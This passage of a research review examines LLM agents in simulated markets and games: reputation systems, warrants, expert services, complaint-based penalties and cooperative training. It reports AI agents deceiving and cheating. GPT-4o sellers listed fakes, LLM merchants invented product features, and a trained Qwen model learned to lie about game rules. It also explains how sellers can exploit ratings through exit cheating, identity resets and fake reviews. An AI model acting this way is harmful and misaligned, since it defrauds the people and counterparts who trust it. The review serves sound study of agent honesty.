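The trust scores in the saboteur experiment come closest to a reputation for softness, because they summarised past conduct and carried over to later negotiations. However, they combined willingness to compromise with consistency, and the main aim was to find the saboteur. Miceli-Barone and colleagues told agents how far a counterpart could go, not how far it usually goes. A buyer who can afford $3 for a bag of rice may never have paid more than $2.20. Liang and Xu told agents how patient their counterparts were, which describes how much they lose by waiting, not how they behaved in the past.

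In these results, models often gained nothing from information more precise than a reputation, so they might exploit a soft reputation less than the students in Glick and Croson's class did. But a record of conceding may be easier to use than a list of priorities or a reservation value, because the obvious response is to open with a higher demand. High opening demands seem to work well against current models.

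A model that ignores a counterpart's record of conceding by default might use it if told how. Grok made little use of its trust scores until the prompt explained what to do with them, and an owner could just as easily tell an agent to demand more from anyone who usually gives way. Training could have a similar effect. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise profit, the agents got better deals and became more dishonest. An agent that tends to concede therefore cannot assume that its counterparts will stay as bad at exploiting information as the untrained models were.

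## Do ratings restrain AI sellers in a market?

While a record of conceding can harm the agent that has it, a good record in a market with ratings can harm buyers, because a seller can use it to gain their trust and then cheat them. The buyer is the cooperative partner here because she pays before she can check the goods. Once the seller has her money, it has nothing to fear from her in that sale, so cheating her is opportunistic.

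### How can a seller exploit its own good rating?

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, objected that researchers often tested reputation systems only against simple agents that cheat at random, whereas a motivated cheat chooses when to cheat. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, draw on that work to describe five weaknesses that a seller could exploit.

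The simplest way for a seller to get around ratings is to cheat just before leaving the market, when a bad rating can no longer hurt its sales. The chain store is in the same position in its last town, where it has no later entrants to deter.

A seller can also make many small honest sales and then one large dishonest one. Suppose it sells fifty phone cases for $10 each and then takes $5,000 for a watch that it never sends. Its beta score falls only from about 0.98 to 0.96, because the formula ignores the size of a sale, yet buyers received goods for only 9% of the money they paid. The seller could cheat four buyers in a row and still have a score of 0.91.

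If ratings take time to appear, a seller can cheat everyone who buys in the meantime. Sellers have a similar chance when a market opens, because none of them has a record yet.

Registering under a new name resets a seller's beta score to 0.5, which raises the score if the seller has more negative reports than positive ones. A seller that cheats its first customer therefore benefits from changing its name immediately, while one with fifty honest sales could collect fifty complaints before a new name would raise its score. Fake reviews add to the benefit, since five positive ones raise a new seller's score from 0.5 to 0.86.

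Human sellers seem to do some of these things. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the feedback histories of eBay sellers. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing 5% to shrinking 8%. Buyers reacted much more strongly than the small change in a beta score would suggest. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage.

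Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Lei and colleagues cite a 44% increase. Some sellers probably cheated or stopped trying because they planned to leave. But poor service may also have led to bad ratings that drove sellers out, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the timing alone.

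In a 2004 version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu modelled a seller who makes less effort after a first bad rating because he has less reputation left to protect. In their model, sellers with bad records might also return under new identities, and good sellers could gain by earning good feedback as buyers before they sold anything.

### Did GPT-4o sellers exploit the ratings?

Lei and colleagues built a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. All ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In each round, a seller had $18 to spend on making goods. A high-quality item cost $4 to make and was worth $12 to a buyer, while a low-quality item cost $2 and was worth $4. The market set the price at $8 for anything advertised as high quality and $3 for anything advertised as low quality.

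Sellers could advertise either kind of item as the other. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying, then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Everyone could later see each seller's totals. From a certain round on, sellers could also discard their records and start again.

The seller's profit on each item was

profit = price for the advertised quality − cost of the actual quality − any forfeited deposit

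There were no deposits in the first version of the market, so the possible results were:

| Actual and advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| **High, advertised as high** | $4 | $4 |
| **Low, advertised as low** | $1 | $1 |
| **Low, advertised as high** | $6 | −$4 |
| **High, advertised as low** | −$1 | $9 |

With $18, a seller could make four honest high-quality items and earn $16, or nine fakes and earn $54.

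Bad ratings did not reduce sales, because buyers bought every item on sale in every run. A seller maximizing only profit would therefore have sold only fakes from the first round. But only 13% of the items the GPT-4o sellers sold were fakes, an average of 46 out of 357 per run. They may have held back because they believed the statement in their prompt that a better rating might attract more buyers.

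Lei and colleagues measured intent by questioning every seller in every round, and they kept the questions out of the seller's memory. Each question described one of the five weaknesses and offered a choice between an exploitative answer and a compliant one.

| Situation in the question | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|
| **The market is about to close and delete the seller's reputation** | 100% |
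| **The seller has many bad reviews and can reset its identity** | 63% |
| **The market has just opened and buyers can't see any history** | 43% |
| **Cutting prices would quickly build a high reputation** | 23% |
| **Ratings appear after a delay** | 16% |

These percentages are shares of the 100 answers in each run, so 23% does not mean that 23% of the sellers had a fixed plan. The wording may also explain some of the differences. The exploitative answer about delayed ratings described a plan to "act dishonestly", while the one about the market closing described switching to low quality to maximise profit. The question about cutting prices is a weak measure of fraud, because an honest newcomer might cut prices too, and sellers in this market could not set prices.

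The sellers' behaviour did not match their unanimous answer to a hypothetical question about the final round. In the runs with published round-by-round figures, the ten sellers made a combined average of 10 to 13 low-quality items per round from the second round through the last. They could have made 90 in the last round if they had all switched to low quality. However, their written reasoning turned more towards deception in rounds 8 to 10.

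There is better evidence that sellers used some of the weaknesses. In the runs with the questions, they listed about 132 fakes per run, or 26% of their items. It is unclear why this was so much higher than the 46 in the other ratings-only runs. Sellers also reset their identities about 11 times per run. A seller could take only one action per round, so one that reset lost a round's sales and gained nothing in a market where buyers ignored ratings.

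### What did warrants change?

In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim about an item with a warrant, a deposit they lost if the claim was false. The deposit on a high-quality claim was $8. A buyer who received a low-quality item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. A seller whose fake was challenged lost $2 (8 − 2 − 8 = −2).

If buyers challenge with probability *p*, a warranted fake earns the seller 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. Selling a high-quality item honestly earns $4, so honesty is more profitable when *p* is above 1/4. A cheated buyer has good reason to challenge, since she gains $7 by doing so.

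| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| **Items sold** | 357 | 462 |
| **Honest high-quality items** | 216 | 365 |
| **Fakes** | 46 | 14 |
| **Sellers' total profit** | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| **Buyers' total gain** | $776 | $1,485 |

With warrants, fakes fell by more than two thirds compared with ratings alone, and both sides did better. Only $127 of the total improvement of $709 came from buyers losing less on fakes. Nearly all the rest came from sellers making more high-quality goods. Buyers bought everything in both markets, so sales must have risen because sellers listed more. Lei and colleagues instead suggest that buyers found warranted claims more credible. Judging by the published quantities, sellers spent about 64% of their production budgets with ratings alone and about 92% with warrants.

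The deposits may have had little direct effect. The profits in the table are exactly what sellers would have earned if they had never lost a deposit, so either the remaining fakes had no warrants or buyers did not challenge them. A purely selfish seller would have sold fakes without warrants and kept the full $6, since buyers bought unwarranted items too. The drop in cheating therefore seems to come from how GPT-4o reacted to the rules, which described the penalties for misleading claims in detail. With ratings alone, sellers often reasoned about repairing damaged trust, while with warrants they reasoned more often about quality and truthful advertising.

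Warrants would restrain sellers more if buyers were choosier. Lei and colleagues show that with ratings alone, buyers who expect sellers to cheat would refuse every claim of high quality, and only low-quality goods would sell. With warrants, buyers can refuse claims of high quality that have no deposit behind them. An honest seller then attaches a warrant to every high-quality item, because it gets the deposit back, while a seller that cheats either loses the deposit or finds no buyer.

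The researchers also tried to put sellers under financial pressure by posting messages about rising platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. With ratings alone, sellers sold between 7 and 10 fakes per run. Warrants reduced this to none with the fee messages and one with the debt messages, but only from 10 to 8 in the price war. There were fewer fakes in these runs than in the earlier markets without pressure, so they don't show that pressure causes cheating. Sellers in these runs could also talk to each other, which may have affected their honesty.

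All these results come from one older model, with five runs per condition. But an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues also found that warrants reduced cheating by LLM sellers when the buyers were people.

### Do repeat customers keep experts honest?

Someone who takes a car to a mechanic may never know whether it needed the expensive repair, whereas a buyer of electronics can at least see what arrived. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied this kind of service with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

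Four experts competed for four consumers over 16 rounds. In each round, a consumer had either a serious or a minor problem, with equal probability. A cheap treatment cost the expert $2 and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth $10 to the consumer. A consumer who stayed out of the market received $1.60.

Experts could cheat by undertreating a serious problem, overtreating a minor one, or overcharging by giving the cheap treatment at the expensive price. Consumers could recognise experts they had used before in some markets, but in others the experts' labels changed every round. There were no public ratings, so each consumer knew only her own experience.

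Erlei and Meub either gave the experts no goal or told them to care only about their own income, about fairness, or about the two sides' joint income. They compared the results with Dulleck and colleagues' earlier experiment on people.

| Experts | Undertreated when anonymous | Undertreated when recognisable | Overcharged when anonymous | Overcharged when recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
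| **AI, no goal** | 100% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| **AI, own income** | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| **AI, fairness** | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| **AI, joint income** | 6% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

Human experts undertreated and overcharged less when customers could recognise them. Recognition affected AI experts far less than their instructions did. AI experts with no goal undertreated less but overcharged more when recognisable. However, they planned to overcharge slightly less across all four consumers, including those who went elsewhere, so the increase may reflect which experts consumers chose. Recognisable AI experts planned to overtreat more often if their goal was fairness (by about 22 percentage points) or joint income (by about 11).

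Repeated dealings did not restrain the selfish experts because consumers did not punish dishonesty. If an expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the high price, a consumer can expect $5 minus that price. Prices were in whole dollars, so she should stay out unless the high price is $3 or less. The GPT-5.1 consumers began using experts once the high price had fallen to roughly $4 to $6, and kept coming back after losing money. Those who dealt with recognisable selfish experts earned an average of $0.87 per round, about half of what they would have received by staying out.

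Consumers would have gained little by switching experts, because almost every selfish expert cheated. To put pressure on the experts, they would have had to refuse all of them, or return only to one that had solved a serious problem. Most instead chose mainly by price. Each expert who had any customers served about three of the four consumers on average, compared with 1.5 in markets of people, so an expert had much to gain from a low price.

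The effect of recognition on total income is harder to interpret. Recognition lowered income from about $15 to $10 per round in markets with selfish experts, and raised it in markets where experts had no goal. But if half of all problems are serious and experts never treat them properly, a market of four consumers should earn no more than $12. The $15 suggests that consumers in the selfish markets without recognition happened to have more minor problems, so recognition may not have caused the whole difference.

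A legal duty to solve the problem worked better. In one-round markets, consumers usually avoided the selfish experts, but every consumer took part when experts were liable for unsolved problems. Selfish experts still overcharged, which moved money from consumers to experts but left no problems unsolved.

### Can a platform penalise lies it cannot check?

An online platform often can't find out whether a jacket is waterproof or a cream is organic, but it can count complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that uses only those complaints and tested it with LLM merchants writing listings for real products. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features, and could add further claims.

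The merchants still invented features when they were told to be honest. With six different honesty instructions and pressure to beat competitors, 43 to 93% of the features they added were false. Only a warning that complaints would damage a merchant's reputation helped much, and only with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other two models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, still made false claims most of the time.

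Some of this lying was a defence against rivals, since under one form of pressure merchants were told that they would lose sales if they left out a feature that a competitor advertised. It still harmed buyers. When LLM buyers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, Gemma picked the false one 80% of the time and the other three models did so at least 95% of the time.

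The platform gives each merchant a rating *r* between 0 and 1. The rating recovers gradually by itself, but complaints lower it by

penalty = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

Here *D* is the complaint rate, τ is the highest complaint rate that carries no penalty, *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for highly rated merchants. In the simulation, satisfied buyers complain by mistake 5% of the time. The platform only penalizes complaint rates above 7.5%, so an honest merchant loses nothing at the usual rate of mistaken complaints. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, so at a complaint rate of 17.5%, the penalty is 0.1*c* for a merchant with the lowest rating and 0.46*c* for one with the highest.

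The new penalty is harsher on trusted merchants because their buyers are assumed to be less likely to notice a lie and complain. Under the beta score, by contrast, a long good record makes new complaints count for less. In the simulations, honest merchants kept 96% of their sales under the beta score, 91% under a strong flat penalty and 100% under the new penalty. The new penalty also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest merchants with all four models.

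However, the platform can't measure how much less often buyers complain about trusted merchants, so it has to guess this value (λ). The simulation used the same assumption to generate the complaints, which gave this design an advantage it might not have in a real market.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of merchants who lied, and it barely changed what those merchants claimed. To change their claims, Yang and colleagues added a note to a merchant's prompt after its rating fell, telling it that something it had changed in its last listing was hurting its sales and that it should reverse the change. When the note disappeared after the rating recovered, merchants started lying again. A version that stayed in the prompt reduced the share of added features that were false by about 60 percentage points for the two most dishonest models, and by 17 and 34 points for the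 others. A neutral note of similar length had almost no effect.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the note never mentioned lying and merchants kept lying when their ratings could not fall. But no group received the same note without the penalty, so the merchants may simply have followed an instruction to undo their last change. The note also has to go into the merchant's own prompt, and an owner who profits from false claims has little reason to put it there.

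An agent told to exploit the rate of complaints that the platform forgives usually lied too often and lost its rating, but it still misled 24 to 35% of buyers. An agent that calculated perfectly could stay just below that rate indefinitely, but would mislead only about 2% of buyers. If mistaken complaints were four times as common, the platform would have to forgive more complaints, and the share of buyers misled by this agent would rise to 12.5%.

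### What would make cheating unprofitable?

Suppose that buyers, unlike the GPT-4o buyers in TruthMarketTwin, refuse to deal with any seller that has a negative rating, and that ratings appear before the next round. A seller that cheats then makes no more sales. In TruthMarketTwin's market, a seller earns $16 from an honest round and $54 from a cheating one, so its best plan is to be honest for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth, which earns 9 × 16 + 54 = $198. If buyers ignore ratings, it can cheat in all ten rounds and earn $540. Buyers who act on ratings therefore remove most of the incentive to cheat, but a seller still gains by cheating just before it leaves. If ratings appear one round later, it can cheat in the last two rounds.

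This protection fails if a seller can discard its record for free and buyers trust newcomers. A seller that cheats in one round and spends the next getting a new identity earns $54 every two rounds, compared with $32 from honest trade. Honest trade would earn more only if a new identity cost more than $22 on top of the lost round. Resnick and colleagues proposed charging newcomers an entry fee or giving them worse prices. Either could impose that cost, but honest newcomers would pay it too.

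Unlike those two remedies, a deposit deters a seller that is leaving for good, because the seller risks losing money on the current sale. A seller of nine warranted fakes would bring in $54 but lose $72 in deposits if buyers challenged them all. Deposits work like the contracts in *CoopEval*, except that a buyer has to refuse claims of high quality made without a deposit and challenge false claims. A buyer's owner could write both rules into ordinary software instead of leaving them to a language model that may choose the lowest price or the longest list of features.

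## Can an AI agent be trained to cooperate without being exploited?

A buyer's software can require a deposit, but nobody can write a rule for every offer and message in a negotiation. An owner could instead train an agent to cooperate only with partners who cooperate, but the usual training method tends to produce agents that defect.

### Why does ordinary training lead to defection?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring the results of its actions and making the actions that scored well more likely. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used it to train language models on repeated social dilemmas. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing.

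Two agents that each cooperate 80% of the time, whatever the other has done, average 2.76 points a round. Defecting earns an agent 4.2 points on average and cooperating only 2.4, so training makes both defect more. By the time each cooperates half the time, defecting still earns twice as much (3 points against 1.5), but their average has dropped to 2.25. Training continues until both always defect and earn 1 point a round. Each change would have raised an agent's score if its partner had stayed the same, but both were changing, so both scores fell.

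Standard learning algorithms treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment. An agent trained this way can still learn to avoid retaliation if its partner already retaliates, because retaliation lowers the agent's score later in the same game. But as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, the agent does not consider how its actions will influence what others learn. If neither agent retaliates reliably at the start, neither has much reason to stop defecting.

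### What happened to language models?

Small neural networks usually start such training with no social habits, whereas language models have already absorbed human norms. To test whether those norms would keep the models cooperative, Piche and colleagues trained several small open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google, each playing against itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's score started above the score for mutual defection and fell towards it. The models also became greedy in two bargaining games, one of which, Trust-and-Split, involved conversation.

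In each round of Trust-and-Split, both players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. They then split ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Both players send a message and then request a number of coins. If they request more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. At the end of the round, the game reveals the hands and the requests, so each player can find out whether the other lied.

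Two honest players would give all ten coins to the player with the winning hand, who would score 100 points while the other scored 0. Because each player wins half the time, both would average 50 points. If both always ask for all the coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so both average 27.5. Models that went through ordinary training told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

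Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to outperform it. The small model had learned to claim, for example, that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS accepted this and used its reasoning for arithmetic. A single training run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Both opponents were running at low reasoning effort, and a model that reasoned for longer might catch such a simple lie.

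Rewarding each agent for the two players' joint earnings teaches agents to cooperate, but greedy agents can exploit them. Agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents, they scored 17.5 while their opponents scored 50.6, as one would expect of unconditional cooperators.

### How does Advantage Alignment work?

Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). The method assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own return and is more likely to choose an action when it expects a higher return from it. An agent can then influence its partner by rewarding helpful actions later in the game. This raises the partner's return from those actions, which it should then choose more often.

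An earlier method, LOLA, applied the same idea by simulating the partner's next learning step. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for a language model.

Both ordinary training and Advantage Alignment use an action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

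credit in round *t* = *A*₁(*t*) + βγ × *A*₂(*t*) × Σ γ^(*t* − *k*) *A*₁(*k*), summed over all earlier rounds *k*

Here *A*₁ is the agent's advantage and *A*₂ is its partner's. The sum measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far, with recent rounds weighted more heavily because γ is below 1. The strength of the added term depends on β, and when β is zero, only ordinary training is left.

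Suppose that defecting now has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −3 for its partner, while cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. In the only earlier round, the agent's advantage was either 2 or −2. These advantages are invented, but β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 are the values Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
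|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | −1 | 1 |
| **Advantage Alignment, after a good round** | 1.43 | −1.43 |
| **Advantage Alignment, after a bad round** | −3.43 | 3.43 |

Ordinary training favours defection regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Advantage Alignment favours cooperation after a good round and defection after a bad one. Duque and colleagues found that small networks trained with it played much like tit-for-tat.

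The method needs a reliable estimate of each advantage, which is difficult when luck affects the score. In Trust-and-Split, an agent can do well simply because it was dealt winning hands. Piche and colleagues dealt the same hands in a group of *K* games and compared each game with the rest:

advantage = return in this game − average return in the other *K* − 1 games

The return is what the agent earns from that round on, with later rounds counting for less. If four games with the same hands return 60, 40, 50 and 30 points, the first has an advantage of 20, because the other three average 40. This group-relative baseline removes the luck of the deal without needing a second network to predict scores.

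The agent also played about half its training games against earlier versions of itself, so that it would not adapt only to its current strategy. Training requires both players' rewards, but the finished agent sees only what an ordinary player would.

### Did it resist exploitation?

The table shows average points per round over eight training runs. In Split No-Comm, players bargain over hats, books and balls without exchanging messages, and they know how much each side values the items. The cooperators in Trust-and-Split are the agents trained on joint earnings.

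| First player and second player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Two Advantage Alignment agents** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Advantage Alignment and cooperator** | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment and greedy agent** | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| **Cooperator and greedy agent** | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| **Two greedy agents** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

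Agents trained with Advantage Alignment did much better with each other than greedy agents did with each other, and they lost little when they faced greedy opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and with other cooperators. Against an opponent that always defected, they lost mainly in the first round.

In a harder test, Piche and colleagues checked whether a new agent could learn to exploit the Advantage Alignment agents. They kept those agents fixed and used ordinary training on their opponents, as they had against GPT-OSS. This time the opponents learned to cooperate, because defecting no longer earned them a higher reward.

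The agents earned more than unconditional cooperators in both bargaining games, but two of the eight training runs in each game failed and produced greedy agents, which may account for some of the difference. If those two did as well against cooperators as other greedy agents, the six successful runs in Trust-and-Split averaged about 43 points to the cooperators' 44, so the successful agents may not have exploited the cooperators at all. The same correction in Split No-Comm leaves 131 points to 114. Full cooperation there would earn each side about 128, so the successful agents seem to have gained a little by exploiting partners that never retaliated.

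Every part of the method mattered in at least one game. Without the alignment term, agents became greedy in all three games. Without earlier versions of themselves to play against, their score in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83. Without the group-relative baseline, their score in Trust-and-Split fell from 41 to 27. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the bargaining games.

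The method did not transfer easily to another model. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings on Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model's output became malformed. Each game also had only two players, and neither knew how the other had behaved in earlier games.

Training against varied partners may achieve something similar without a special term. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The networks played half their games against another learner and half against simple players with random fixed strategies. They had to work out during play whom they were facing, and they learned to cooperate.

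Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. An agent that adapts to its partner during a game can be extorted, so other agents learn to extort it. Two extortioners that are still learning push each other towards cooperation, whereas two with fixed strategies end up defecting against each other permanently.

The networks fell back into mutual defection when they trained only against each other or when they were told at the start what kind of partner they had. An accurate reputation could therefore remove the pressure that made these networks cooperate, although real reputation records contain far less information than the full description the networks received.

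### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

Several months before the Advantage Alignment experiment, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models built for step-by-step reasoning often cooperated less. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, they received 20 tokens, chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group where they couldn't, and then decided how much to contribute. Each group's contributions grew by 60% before its members shared them equally.

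| Model | Average contribution | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 30% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |

All the reasoning models contributed less than the other models, and o1-mini often justified giving nothing as the way to maximise its own payoff. But the reasoning models were all from OpenAI and differed from the others in more than reasoning. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, although the high-effort version and o1-preview had only one run each.

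Comparing the same model with and without extended reasoning is a better test. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other. The developer mattered far more, with average cooperation ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

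Newer reasoning models don't seem especially selfish either. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 52 to 57% of the time, compared with 43 to 57% for three older models without extended reasoning. In a game where cooperating was always best for the player, the newer models always cooperated, but the older ones did so only about 60% of the time. Some of the older models' choices therefore reflected confusion rather than a social preference.

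The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortioners. On average, they also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation. They cooperated 62% of the time when a supposed questionnaire had found the partner cooperative, compared with 42% when it had found the partner competitive.

A good reputation did not always protect a generous partner in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible. GPT-5.2 always defected, while Claude always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not if it had a bad one. Reputation may explain why Gemini 3 cooperated, because Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated at the end of Affonso's ten-round games.

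A model that rarely cooperates can still be easy to exploit. GPT-5 nano was the least cooperative model in Affonso's tests, yet in Trust-and-Split it accepted false claims about which hand won.

### When does leaving protect a cooperator?

An agent that meets an exploiter can also leave and find another partner. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, staying to retaliate against a constant defector earns 1 point a round. A cooperator that leaves can expect more than 1 point in the next round if over half of the available partners cooperate. But its leaving doesn't hurt the exploiter if the exploiter finds a new partner just as quickly.

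In a large hypothetical market, 80% of agents cooperate and leave any partner that defects. The other 20% always defect and change partners every round. Any agent without a partner immediately gets a random one, and pairs of cooperators stay together until chance separates them.

| Average length of a cooperative relationship | Cooperators among available partners | Cooperator's average | Exploiter's average |
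|---|---|---|---|
| **5 rounds** | 55% | 1.72 | 2.11 |
| **20 rounds** | 35% | 1.83 | 1.69 |

Cooperators who find each other leave the pool of available partners, so exploiters increasingly meet other exploiters. When relationships last 20 rounds, this lets cooperators earn more than exploiters. If relationships last fewer than nine rounds on average, exploiters earn more, whatever their share of the market.

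Even long relationships don't eliminate exploiters. In the 20-round case, once exploiters make up less than about 12% of the market, they do better than cooperators because at least 44% of their partners cooperate, compared with 35% in the table. A lone exploiter would get 3 points every round.

Making exploiters wait between partners would change this. If a lone exploiter had to sit out one round each time, it would average 1.5 points, less than the 2 that a lasting cooperative pair earns. A shared record could cause such delays by letting cooperators turn away known exploiters, as long as exploiters could not change their names. An agent that leaves an exploiter without reporting it protects itself but not the exploiter's next partner.

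A human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues suggests that cooperation also depends on which groups people can join. Participants at first preferred the group without punishments, but by the end about 93% had chosen the group with punishments, where free-riding had almost disappeared. Free riders could follow cooperators into that group, but they risked punishment if they kept exploiting them. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the experiment for language models, Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with punishments over 99% of the time and o1-mini only 28%.

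Language models may be poor at choosing partners. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents could delegate work to either of two peers over 50 rounds. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when the other was better. The peers differed in quality, not honesty, but an agent with this habit might also stay with an exploiter.

Some models would be vulnerable to an exploiter that moves from one victim to the next. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing partners. But most of the small open models tested were either highly cooperative in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. The experimenters assigned the partners, though, and none of these studies let a language model leave a partner that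 had exploited it.

### Could resistance to exploitation start a conflict?

An agent trained to punish defection may mistake an honest error for defection. In Trust-and-Split, for example, a model that confuses which hand wins makes the same false claim as a model that has learned to lie.

In the published examples, Advantage Alignment agents resumed cooperating once their partner did. This ends a dispute if the partner accepts the punishment without retaliating. But two such agents could keep punishing each other unless one of them sometimes forgives, as in generous tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues did not add accidental moves to their games, so their results don't show how often agents would get stuck punishing each other.

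Other models forgive very little. In Affonso's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in only 4.5% of rounds that followed a partner's defection, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0.3%. Affonso argues that Claude's rate is enough to prevent permanent mutual defection. But at 4.5%, two copies that had both just defected would take about 11 rounds on average before either cooperated, and most of the games lasted ten. These rates include games against scripts that always defected, where forgiveness gains nothing, so the models may be more lenient after a single defection by a partner that usually cooperates.

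An apology may not do much to prevent retaliation. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, some partners showed a regretful face after exploiting the model. In published examples, all three newer models noted that a partner with a cooperative reputation had defected for the first time, and retaliated despite its regret. Retaliating was a sensible defense because the partner was following an extortion script, but an honest partner who had made a mistake would have looked the same.

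Long memories can prolong a conflict. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. Showing the models more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when it saw the last two rounds, but in only 21% when it saw the last 80.

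Liu and colleagues think that a stray defection provokes retaliation, which remains in the history the agents see and encourages more. Much of the cooperation returned when they replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, so length alone had not caused the decline in cooperation. Removing the agents' written reasoning also often reduced the decline. This is better evidence than *Corrupted by Reasoning* provides that deliberation can harm cooperation, at least in long games.

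Showing an agent only the last two rounds would make it forgive sooner, but an exploiter could then defect, cooperate for two rounds and appear to have a clean record. Liu and colleagues instead trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. Since 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of what its partner did.

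Punishment can also leave a group worse off than free-riding does. In the one run of *Corrupted by Reasoning* with o3-mini at high effort, agents contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned 37 per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

Researchers could test the objection by randomly changing a small share of the moves in games between two Advantage Alignment agents and measuring how long the agents take to resume cooperation. They would also need to train a greedy opponent under the same conditions, because an agent that forgives accidents gives exploiters a reason to disguise their defections as mistakes.
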